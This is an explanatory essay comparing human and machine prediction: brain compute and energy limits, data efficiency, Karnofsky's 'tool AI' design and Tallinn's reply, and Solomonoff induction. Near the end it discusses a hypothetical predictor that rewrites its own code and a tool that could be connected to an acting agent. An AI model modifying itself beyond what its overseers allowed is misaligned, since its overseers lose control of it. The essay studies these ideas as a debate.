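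A formula can predict better than people even without carefully chosen weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten facts about each, such as test scores and ratings by fellow students. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless. Researchers then fitted a formula to each student's predictions, without using the actual grades, and these formulas predicted better than the students did, with a correlation of 0.50. A formula that gave all ten facts equal weight reached 0.60.

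The imitation predicts better than the judge because it keeps the judge's general view of which facts matter and drops the inconsistency. People give different answers to the same question depending on mood, tiredness and the case they saw last. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and an expert says 50% on half of such occasions and 90% on the other half. The expert is right on average but gets an average Brier score of 0.25. A crude formula that gives 60% every time is always 10 percentage points too low, but it scores 0.22, close to the best possible score of 0.21. Because the Brier score squares errors, a steady error of 10 points worsens the score by only a quarter as much as swings of 20.

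Equal weights do well partly because useful facts about a person tend to be correlated, so moderate changes to the weights barely change how people are ranked. Equal weights also avoid a problem with weights fitted to a few dozen past cases, which partly reflect chance patterns in those cases.

Dawes took this to an extreme with a formula for judging whether a marriage is happy, which subtracts how often the couple argues from how often they have sex. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that in one set of data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of the 30 happy couples did the reverse. The formula therefore sorted 40 of the 42 couples correctly, but the sample was very small and nobody asked an expert to judge the same couples.

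A formula that takes a weighted sum of ten facts also needs only about 20 FLOP, far less than a brain uses to make the same prediction. Its advantage in accuracy is much smaller, as the 65 level results show. And the formulas depend on people to choose the right facts and measure them. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. An observer who learns that the person has just broken a leg should overrule it. So these studies show that people are bad at combining a fixed list of facts, but not that they are bad at deciding what belongs on the list.

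### A mind on a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would probably be enough to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card, could already do almost that much. Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count of the signals between neurons but chose lower numbers: 10¹⁴ synapses, at most one spike per second at each, and one FLOP per spike.

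Byrnes thinks a program could need much less than this, because engineers who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a chip without imitating neurons. His example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, to imitate the console perfectly. But in the 1990s people played the same games, with a few imperfections, on 25-megahertz PCs. Byrnes guesses that a similar shortcut would reduce the computation needed to match the brain by a factor of 100, but says he has not justified that number.

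Byrnes's argument only partly supports Tallinn. He thinks the brain's methods are mostly good, and that leaving out irrelevant functions such as smell would save perhaps a factor of two. The large savings come from running those methods on hardware that suits them better.

Other researchers think one FLOP per spike is far too low. One of them, who goes by davidad, puts the figure about a thousand times higher, because the chemistry by which synapses learn is complicated and changes many times a second. The estimate would be much lower for a brain that only used what it already knew.

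The most detailed reply to Byrnes was about memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from memory. A commenter pointed out that a graphics card reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s only when it can use each number many times after fetching it. A program running a single mind would use each synapse's strength about once before fetching the next. At roughly one byte per operation, it would have to fetch 10¹⁴ bytes per second. One card can fetch only 10¹², so the program would take about 100 cards. An engineer who works on AI hardware similarly estimated that 48 data-centre chips could do the brain's arithmetic, but that it would take about 960 to hold all its synapse strengths.

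Byrnes replies that a program doesn't need to store every synapse separately. He estimates that a tenth of the cortex mainly holds the kind of knowledge a language model holds, and that this would compress to about a gigabyte. The whole cortex would then compress to about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read in full 100 times a second. Zheng and Meister reached a similar total, about 5 gigabytes, from the rate at which people take in information. Byrnes later allowed for 100 gigabytes, which would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory.

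The commenter answered that compact storage is slow to use. A system that packs its knowledge tightly may have to process nearly all of it to retrieve any one fact, whereas the brain spreads its knowledge out and activates only a small part at a time. If so, the brain's apparently wasteful storage saves computation. Byrnes doubts this because GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, seems to need about a tenth as much computation for one step as the brain's language areas need for one thought. The commenter's own figures made the two roughly equal. The comparison doesn't settle whether the commenter is right, because it depends on treating a model's step as equivalent to a thought. Even if such a mind needed 100 graphics cards, that would be a small installation for a data centre, but the mind could not run on an ordinary gaming computer.

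### Evolution's head start

Tallinn's list was a reply to Karnofsky's argument that the human method of prediction may be very hard to improve, even for a very clever designer. Karnofsky pointed out that evolution developed this method by trial and error in the real world over millions of years. To improve on it, a machine would need some way to test whether each change helped. In chess this is easy, because a computer can play thousands of games and count the wins. Karnofsky thought that a similar test of general intelligence would need a perfect simulation of the entire real world.

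Suppose a change to a mind improves its forecasts of elections and prices but makes it slightly worse at coping with disasters that happen once in a generation. Evolution would tend to remove the change over enough generations, but a designer with a year of test results would probably keep it. More intelligence wouldn't necessarily help, because the designer would still lack experience of how the change works out. Karnofsky thought a machine might be able to cure every disease but not to find a change that it knew would improve its predictions in every domain.

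He replied to Tallinn's four reasons the same day. He wrote that if people worked out the human method and ran a pure form of it on a computer, they would already have removed the biases and gained the advantages of a non-human mind. He accepted that human cognition is recent and that evolution worked under constraints, but thought it unclear whether these points outweighed evolution's "huge head start". He thought there was a substantial probability that a machine could improve its own method efficiently, and also a substantial probability that it could not.

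Evolution's head start is probably worth less than its length suggests. Evolution was slow because an animal's survival or death carries little information about which of its behaviours helped, while a program can learn from each prediction it gets wrong. Sight and movement also evolved for much longer than abstract reasoning, so Karnofsky's argument may hold for the older abilities and fail for the newer ones. And Meehl's formulas show that people can improve on their own way of making predictions without repeating evolution. But each formula answers only one kind of question, with plenty of past cases to check it against, whereas Karnofsky's argument concerns improvements that work everywhere.

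To show that human cognition is far from efficient, someone would have to build a system that does the full range of human work on much less computation than the brain uses, with its memory traffic included in the total. Success at single tasks isn't enough, because the brain's extra capacity may keep it flexible. Karnofsky's side would have to show that attempts to improve general methods stall without long experience in the real world. One sign would be new designs that keep improving on their designers' tests but not on unfamiliar problems. If records of the past and simulations can adequately replace that experience, designers will have much less need to repeat evolution's trials.

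## The case that the brain is already near physical limits

Karnofsky doubted that a machine could easily improve on the brain's methods. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on the forum LessWrong, doubts that engineers can improve much on its hardware. His *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues that no conventional computer could be much more efficient than the brain if it had to run on 10 watts, lose its heat through a surface the size of the brain's, and learn from one lifetime of experience.

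How close the brain is to physical limits matters mainly for what happens after machines match people. If practical hardware could be a million times more energy-efficient than the brain, engineers could go on improving it a millionfold after the first machine reached human level. Cannell thinks that would take perhaps two decades at recent rates, but machines that did the engineering themselves might do it much faster. If the brain is already close to the limit, little improvement will remain once hardware matches it, and machines will pull ahead gradually. Yudkowsky, whose forecast of a sudden leap Cannell disputes, estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the limit allows.

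Cannell does not think human-level machines are far off. He estimated that anyone who knew the brain's algorithms could train a brain-sized model in roughly a month on about 1,000 graphics processors from 2021, for about $1 million.

### Landauer's limit

A computer erases a bit when it sets a memory cell to 0 whatever the cell held before, so that two possible states become one. Physics conserves information, so the lost distinction has to pass into the surroundings, which it does as heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat this can produce:

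E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 K, the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain's 20 watts could therefore power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Cannell counts 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that each handle a signal about once every two seconds, or 10¹⁴ signals per second, so the brain has enough energy for 70 million erasures per signal. If each signal needed only one erasure, the brain's energy use would be nearly eight orders of magnitude above the limit, an even larger gap than Yudkowsky supposed.

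Cannell thinks each signal needs far more than one erasure at the bare minimum. The energies are easier to compare in electronvolts (eV). Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 eV, and the brain spends about 1.2 million eV per signal. Cannell makes three additions to the minimum:

- **Reliability.** Random thermal motion would leave a switch built to Landauer's minimum in the wrong state about half the time. An error rate of 1% takes about 0.1 eV, and a dependable switch takes about 1 eV.
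- **Precision.** Cannell treats each signal as a multiplication accurate to 8 bits, or 256 levels, which the synapse performs with a quantity of electric charge. A count of N charged particles varies randomly by about √N, so telling 256 levels apart takes roughly 256², or 65,000 particles. At 0.1 eV each, that comes to more than 6,000 eV.
- **Wiring.** Cannell treats a nerve fibre as a row of switches a nanometre long, each of which costs up to 1 eV (about 10⁻¹⁹ joules) for every bit that passes. The brain has about a billion metres of fibre, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, carrying about 10 bits per second. Multiplying gives 10 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt, or about 60,000 eV per signal.

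| What each signal needs | Minimum energy | Brain's energy use as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One erasure at Landauer's minimum | 0.02 eV | 70 million |
| One erasure by a dependable switch | 1 eV | 1.2 million |
| One 8-bit multiplication using charge | 6,000 eV | 200 |
| The same, plus wiring | 70,000 eV | 20 |

Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, which halves every multiple and leaves room for only about a tenfold improvement.

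*Brain Efficiency* also uses heat to explain why the brain isn't smaller or faster. A brain a tenth as wide would have shorter wires but only a hundredth of the surface, and if it could only radiate its 10 watts away, it would reach about 1,180 K. A device built like the brain but running at a chip's billion steps per second would use 10 megawatts. Commenters replied that neither brains nor chips cool mainly by radiation. Fast-flowing water in pipes with a total cross-section of 10 by 10 centimetres could carry away 400 megawatts, so heat limits an animal much more tightly than a machine in a building.

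The problem with today's chips is the energy needed to move data, which is related to the memory bottleneck that critics raised against Byrnes. To run a brain-sized network, a graphics processor would have to move about 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths some 3 centimetres at every step. Using Cannell's figure for the energy lost in wiring, 100 steps per second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this because each synapse both stores its strength and uses it, and Cannell expects efficient AI hardware to do the same.

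### The dispute over the physics

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) rejects all three additions. A reliable switch needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, so only 0.02 eV has to become heat. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to use noisy quantities of charge. A digital device could multiply two 8-bit numbers with less than 0.32 eV, the energy needed to erase 16 bits, and by that standard the brain uses 4 million times the minimum. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

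Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit as heat, as brains do, and he agreed that he should always say "conventional". Hardly anyone is working on machines that would recover that energy. Light can carry signals without the losses of a wire, but its wavelength is about 1,000 times too long for the short connections that dominate a chip. Adding "conventional" makes the claim more defensible but also weaker, because it then rests on engineering limits rather than thermodynamics alone. Inventors often get around engineering limits, and DaemonicSigil points out that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

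The wiring figure looks too high even for conventional hardware. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that an ordinary network cable carries 10 billion bits per second over 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, 20 to 50 times less than Cannell assumes for reliable wires. Cannell replied to similar objections that his model correctly predicts how much charge real wires hold. This suggests that the model describes typical wires well, but the cable shows that its figure isn't a minimum. The cable is also much thicker than a nerve fibre, and a billion metres of it wouldn't fit in a skull. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human nerve fibres may be at or near their physical size limit.

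Cannell later helped fund a contest for the best technical arguments about his analysis. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the contest drew more than 100 detailed comments, and the winners included Byrnes and DaemonicSigil. The judge, a self-described layman, had sympathised with Cannell's view and once given a talk on it, but he became "much more skeptical" and thought the wiring model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

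In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist Wolpert took the brain's heavy energy use as a reason to presume that evolution had optimised it, but said that nobody understands the brain's computation well enough to state the problem precisely. Both could be right, since evolution may have made the brain as efficient as cells allow while leaving it far from the physical limit.

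### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if Cannell is right about the hardware, machines might still pull ahead quickly, because energy may be the wrong measure. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared birds with planes. A bird flies a long way per calorie, but fuel is cheap, and a jet gets from New York to London much faster.

Electricity is cheap too, at least compared with wages. A commenter in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* considered a server that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain to do the same work. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell largely accepts this for the first human-level machines, since he estimates that a worker costs at least 10,000 times as much as the energy a human body uses. His argument has more force as the number of machines grows. At that efficiency, a society of machines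 equal to a billion people would need 20 terawatts, more than all the power the world now uses, so the supply of chips and power could slow growth even if the price of electricity didn't.

Efficient parts can also run a poor algorithm. A person recognises an object in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for only a dozen or so steps between brain regions. Cannell takes this as evidence that the brain's circuits are close to the best possible. A critic in the comments on *Brain Efficiency* thought that using so few steps might itself be wasteful. A programmer who must calculate a sine in two clock ticks needs a giant table of stored answers, whereas one with 200 ticks can use a short formula and almost no memory. Brains are too slow for methods that take thousands of steps in a row, so evolution could never have found such methods.

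Cannell replies that fetching data from a distance takes so much energy that many slow processors, each next to its own memory, usually beat one fast processor. He adds that engineers and evolution have arrived at similar designs. For example, artificial networks trained on natural images learn early layers much like those of the visual cortex. This is fair evidence about vision, though both designs could still be far from the best, and it is weaker evidence about planning or science. Cannell himself calls his case about software "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. He also excludes recent skills such as multiplying large numbers, where he thinks the brain is probably very inefficient.

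A comment on the contest results raises a related problem with counting signals. People can use a chip's FLOP/s for any calculation they choose, but nobody can get 10¹⁴ useful multiplications per second out of a brain. Even if every signal used the least possible energy, we still wouldn't know how many signals thinking requires. So although Cannell's analysis makes a millionfold gain in the energy efficiency of ordinary chips look unlikely, it does little to rule out a large gain from better software.

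### Learning from less data

People look strongest in how little data they need. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

Words may be the wrong unit, because children also see and touch the things that people talk about. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, mostly through the eyes, which is about 1,000 times the roughly 10¹² bits in the text used to train GPT-3. But Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second suggests that people use very little of this data.

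Cannell also argues that machines can already master Go in about as many games as people need. He writes that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, reached champion level after about 40,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in ten years. But the training he cites, 100,000 rounds on 4,000 positions each, comes to 400 million positions, not the 4 million he states. That is about four million games. His example from Atari video games is better. EfficientZero reached human level after two hours of play, although it also evaluated a huge number of imagined positions. A machine can thus make up for a shortage of experience with more computation.

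The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much language a model can learn from a human-sized amount of text. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. One test, BLiMP, pairs sentences such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The first round showed that models can learn robust rules of language from this much text, though Wilcox (2025) notes that they do not yet learn them in a humanlike way.

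By the third round, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. But in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that these models still fell short of people on tests of language understanding. No new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' baselines, which included the previous year's winning design.

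The 2026 round also suggests that grammar takes much less text to learn than knowledge of the world. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the leading models in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. They scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, but only 36% to 41% on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing would give 37.5%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that, with 100 million words, the best score on a test of basic world knowledge was 59.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

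Training models on images as well as text hasn't closed the gap so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no such model beat the baselines, although few teams tried this approach.

The contest may also make the models look more data-efficient than they are. Since 2025 its rules have allowed about ten passes through the data, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words in total, counting repeats. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) objects that a child hears each sentence only once. The organisers had defended repetition by arguing that people can return to what they remember. Some entrants also get help from larger models. The model in *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) led the new multilingual track when it was submitted, partly because it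 was trained on text summarised and translated by a large language model, which had itself learned from far more words.

Another explanation for the gap is that evolution did part of a child's learning. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear fit endless grammars, so children must be born with constraints that rule out most of those grammars. But the genome holds at most 6 billion bits. Even if every gene were about language, that would equal at most 600 million words at Cannell's rate of 10 bits per word. Together with what a child hears, this comes to less than a billion words, compared with trillions for a large language model.

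Evolution therefore can't have supplied the equivalent of the missing text, but it may have supplied a better way to learn, since a short rule can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Cannell agrees that machine learning researchers probably still have more to learn from the brain about this. If engineers found such a method, they could apply it to the trillions of words that machines already train on. The resulting system might be far ahead of people even on hardware no more efficient than the brain.

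## The case that a fixed predictor can surpass people

Karnofsky thought that if engineers worked out how people learn and predict, they could build a machine that predicted far better than people without ever changing its own code.

### From arithmetic to prediction

The argument starts from arithmetic. In the emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn, Karnofsky pointed out that computers vastly surpassed people at arithmetic almost as soon as engineers got them to do it at all. The machines ran procedures that people already understood, only faster and more reliably, and none of them rewrote its own code. He thought prediction could go the same way:

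1. People turn data into predictions by some method.
2. If researchers understood that method well enough, they could write it as a program.
3. A computer could run the program on better hardware than a brain, with more data than anyone could read.
4. The computer would then predict far better than people, without altering itself at any point.

The second step is the hardest, because nobody can write out how a diplomat judges whether a treaty will last the way a schoolchild can write out the rules of long division. The third step is also less secure for prediction than for arithmetic, where a faster calculator gets more sums right per second. A faster forecaster is more accurate only if the extra thinking improves the forecast. Reliability is a safer source of improvement than speed. In a small example of this, the formulas that researchers fitted to the Illinois students' predictions beat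 the students by applying the students' own method consistently.

Karnofsky also expected people to build such a predictor directly instead of starting a program that improves itself. He thought the programmers would have to understand what general intelligence consists of before they could judge the program's changes to itself, and that anyone who understood that could already write the predictor.

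He added that the best chess programs had come mostly from people writing good algorithms for fast hardware, not from programs teaching themselves. That is no longer true, because AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned by playing against themselves, without anyone explaining good play to them. But their designers chose the network layout and the learning rule in advance, and training changed only the weights. These programs count against Karnofsky's view that people must understand a skill before a machine can surpass them at it, but they support his view that a fixed architecture can surpass people.

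### The "Google Maps" design

Karnofsky's first sketch of the predictor had two lines of code. One line calculates a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, and the other prints it. He later expanded this into a planner that would work like Google Maps. The user states a goal, and the program then:

1. turns the goal into a way of scoring outcomes;
2. predicts the outcome of every action on a fixed list, using a fixed set of data;
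3. keeps the action with the best score;
4. reports that action, with predictions for different times and conditions.

Like Google Maps, which doesn't drive the car, this program wouldn't carry out its plans. A user who dislikes a plan can add constraints and run the program again, as a driver can ask for a different route. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn answered with three cases, and his answer depended on whether such a program could predict the effects of changing its own code.

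Karnofsky (2012) called the design "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research group that Tallinn supported and Yudkowsky worked for. A tool and an agent both first use their data to calculate which action would do most to achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the calculation to a person. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky suspected that intelligence always allows this separation, though he wasn't highly confident.

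One objection was that a good predictor would need to gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool would work with the data it was given and could report if it needed more. He also accepted that people might get a better tool by putting one through a set number of rounds of self-improvement. He claimed only that self-modification isn't necessary.

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) pointed out that no program could check every possible action. A plan with 20 steps and 100 options at each step has 10⁴⁰ versions. Even Google Maps doesn't examine every route. The design therefore also needs a way to find promising plans, and the quality of its answers will depend on that method.

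Yudkowsky also doubted that the brain contains a single prediction method for engineers to copy. His example was the Rubik's cube. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can find such solutions by ordinary thinking. People succeeded by studying the structure of the problem and writing a program that used a better method than their own. A predictor meant to outdo humanity would also have to do original research and write code.

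This is a good objection to a predictor that only runs a copy of human intuition, but it doesn't show that the predictor must modify itself. As Yudkowsky himself noted, the researchers solved the cube without redesigning their brains. They wrote and ran a separate program, which counts as using a tool. A fixed predictor could do the same if it were designed to write and run programs. Yudkowsky thought it "unlikely, but not impossible" that people could use an understanding of how thinking works to build a smarter-than-human system of this kind, without self-improvement.

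A later proposal, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, drops the list of actions. Its system would learn to fill in missing pieces of the data on the internet. A user could then ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years, and find the cure in the answer. The search covers only events the system rates as plausible, so it is far smaller than a search through every action. But a plausible scenario can still leave out the detail that makes a treatment work. The proposal suggests a descendant of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as a practical version. It names Solomonoff induction as the theoretical upper limit, which is also the strongest support for the idea that a predictor can stay fixed.

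### One rule for every computable pattern

Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published a general rule for prediction in 1964. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents it as a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. The rule uses every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones.

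Write the data as a string *x* of 0s and 1s. The rule gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. It then adds up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with *x*:

M(*x*) = sum of 2^(−length) over programs whose output begins with *x*

The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(*x* followed by 1) divided by M(*x*). A program's weight is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 2⁻¹⁰ for a particular 10-bit program. M(*x*) is therefore the chance that a computer running random code would produce output beginning with *x*.

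Suppose the data are twenty 1s in a row and, for simplicity, only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints 1s forever. The other is 15 bits long and switches to 0s after the twentieth symbol. The shorter program has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the longer one, so the rule gives a probability of 32/33, or 97%, to another 1. If a 0 comes instead, the shorter program no longer fits, and the same rule, unchanged, now predicts 0s because only the longer program remains.

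Solomonoff also proved a limit on how much error the rule can make. Suppose some process produces the data with definite probabilities, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the result, which for yes-or-no data is:

expected total of (rule's probability − true probability)² ≤ K ln 2 / 2

The proof uses log loss. An equivalent form of the rule mixes all computable processes and gives the true one a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. The mixture therefore gives any data at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true process gives them, so the rule's total log loss is at most K ln 2 more than that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. On each prediction, the expected extra log loss is at least twice the squared gap between the rule's probability and the true one, so the squared gaps add up,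 in expectation, to at most half of K ln 2.

If the shortest description of the process takes 1,000 bits, the limit is

1,000 × 0.693 / 2 ≈ 347.

On average, the rule's total Brier score can exceed that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities by at most this amount, no matter how many predictions it makes. Over a million predictions, the average excess is at most 0.00035, which corresponds to a typical gap of less than 2 percentage points between the rule's probabilities and the true ones. Even if the rule goes on predicting forever, the gap will be 10 points or more at most about 34,700 times, on average.

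Irreducible uncertainty remains, so the rule still can't predict a fair coin. The bound also doesn't determine when the errors come, and many could come late if the process suddenly changes its behaviour. K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages can increase K by as much as the length of a program that translates one into the other, so a 2,000-bit translator could raise the limit by 693.

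Comparing the rule with people is more useful for Karnofsky's argument. The treatise shows that the rule does almost as well as any computable predictor, even where the true process is not computable. If an H-bit program could reproduce a person's method of prediction, the rule's total log loss would exceed that person's by at most about H ln 2, given the same data.

If the human genome's 6 billion bits were enough to specify how a newborn learns, the rule's total log loss could exceed a person's by at most about 4 billion. Over 10¹² yes-or-no predictions, that averages 0.004 per prediction, and the average keeps shrinking as the predictions continue. Where some other program predicts better than people do, the rule will eventually match that program and so surpass them. In the long run, a single unchanging rule would therefore do at least as well as people.

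### What the rule costs

No computer can run Solomonoff's rule exactly. That would require identifying every program that will eventually print the right symbols, but some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can approximate M(*x*) by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Its running total will rise towards the true value, but nobody can tell how large the remaining gap is.

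Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) extends the rule from predicting to choosing actions, and then gives a computable version. This version, usually called AIXItl, is computable because it considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each one for at most *t* steps before every action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

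A program could win this contest by overestimating its rewards, so AIXItl first checks every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proven never to do this. Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits that has such a proof. The guarantee doesn't cover a program that acts well but can't produce high estimates for its choices in the time allowed.

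AIXItl's code is very short, but running it takes about *t* × 2ˡ steps for each action. For programs of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, 2ˡ is roughly 10³⁰. Even if each program ran for a single step, a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 40,000 years to choose one action. AIXItl also has to search for proofs, which typically takes far longer because the proofs are much longer than the programs.

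### Legg's theorems

Solomonoff's rule is simple and powerful but not computable, and researchers had hoped to find a computable rule that was just as simple and powerful. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that none exists. Legg counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes.

For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the symbols before it, so a program can produce the sequence by running the predictor and reversing each answer. Using probabilities doesn't help much, because the program can always write whichever symbol the predictor rates less likely, and the predictor will then do no better than chance.

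The program that produces this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, so any simple predictor fails on at least one simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of about *n* bits or more. Legg showed that predictors of roughly this size exist. The requirement holds even with unlimited time and data, so it seems to rule out a short program that learns everything people might want to predict.

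Legg's theorems apply equally to systems that rewrite themselves, so they give those systems no advantage over fixed ones. A self-modifying program that works without outside help is still a program, and its starting code determines everything it later becomes. Someone could run a copy of it, rewrites included, and reverse each prediction to produce a sequence that the program always gets wrong. If the human method of prediction is computable, there is also a sequence that a person would always get wrong.

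The sequences that defeat simple predictors are also very unusual. Legg proved that one short, fixed program can learn every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute once *n* is large enough. After seeing *n* symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts from the first one whose output matches those symbols. It can fail only on sequences that are practically impossible to compute. The computation behind weather and economies probably doesn't grow exponentially from day to day, so there is little reason to expect such sequences from them. A rival with a copy of the predictor and enough computing power to run it would be a more realistic danger.

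Like AIXItl, Legg's short program is far too slow to use. After seeing 50 symbols, it would need about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to predict the next one. A practical predictor can't search through every possibility, so it will need a good deal of built-in knowledge about which patterns to expect.

Training can supply that knowledge while the architecture stays fixed. Legg's measure of complexity covers the whole trained predictor, including any learned weights, so a predictor can be complex even if its code is simple. A few thousand lines of code can define a network and its learning rule, while a billion 16-bit weights can hold up to 16 billion bits.

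The extra complexity has to come from the data, though, and a system with many weights isn't necessarily complex. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from its own games, so a short program could recreate its weights by repeating the training with the same random numbers. The trained system is therefore still simple by Legg's measure. But a network trained on records of the world can take in information that no short program could generate.

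The treatise gives an example of how much such information can help. Suppose the data are one complicated picture repeated forever, and the picture's shortest description is a million bits long. Solomonoff's bound initially allows for errors in proportion to that million. Once the predictor has seen the picture, it needs only the instruction to copy it, and it should make very few further errors. In general, future errors depend on how much of the world's complexity is missing from the data the predictor has seen.

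Researchers disagree about how close training brings a language model to Solomonoff's rule. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents training as approximating how the rule weights programs, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison.

Legg also proved that beyond a complexity of around 1,000 bits, no one can prove mathematically that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even when it does. Developers of very general predictors will therefore have to rely mainly on experiment. That fits Tallinn's picture of development as a long series of trials better than it fits a plan to understand the right algorithm and then program it. But it also gives some support to Karnofsky's doubt that a machine could know that a change to its method was an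 improvement in every domain. Tests can still provide good evidence of improvement without a proof.

### Where the two questions meet

Since a fixed rule could match or surpass people in principle, the dispute is about how much computation it would need. *The New AI* notes that AI researchers long neglected the theory of universal prediction partly because they thought it needed far too much computation. People manage with perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP/s because evolution and experience have already narrowed down the patterns they consider. A machine needs a comparable shortcut, either written in by its designers or found through training. Self-modification can't help a machine predict what no computable predictor could learn to predict, but it might find a good shortcut with less computation than people would need to find one.

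## The case that the best predictors will modify themselves

A single unchanging rule could match people in principle, but a predictor that improves its own method might get further on the same computation. In the emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn answered Karnofsky's design, a program that only reports predictions, by listing three possibilities:

- The program can't predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. It is then not really more powerful than the people who built it.
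- It can predict this better than its developers can, and it makes the changes. Each improvement then helps it find the next.
- It could find improvements but doesn't make them. Tallinn thought this unstable, because anyone could connect it to a program that does.

Tallinn at first assumed that a program in the last case must have a protective mechanism that keeps it from acting. Karnofsky replied that a function that calculates and prints a prediction needs no such mechanism. Two days later, Tallinn reworded the case to cover any reason for not acting.

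### Whether a good predictor must be a good programmer

A program could forecast storms far better than any meteorologist and still be no help in finding changes to its learning rule that would improve its forecasts. Contrary to Tallinn's first possibility, the program would then be much more powerful than its builders in one important respect.

Tallinn defended the step a month later by arguing that a predictor that programs badly can't foresee what individual programmers will do, because they program better than it does. The same applies to any other skill the predictor lacks, and people all over the world are using their skills.

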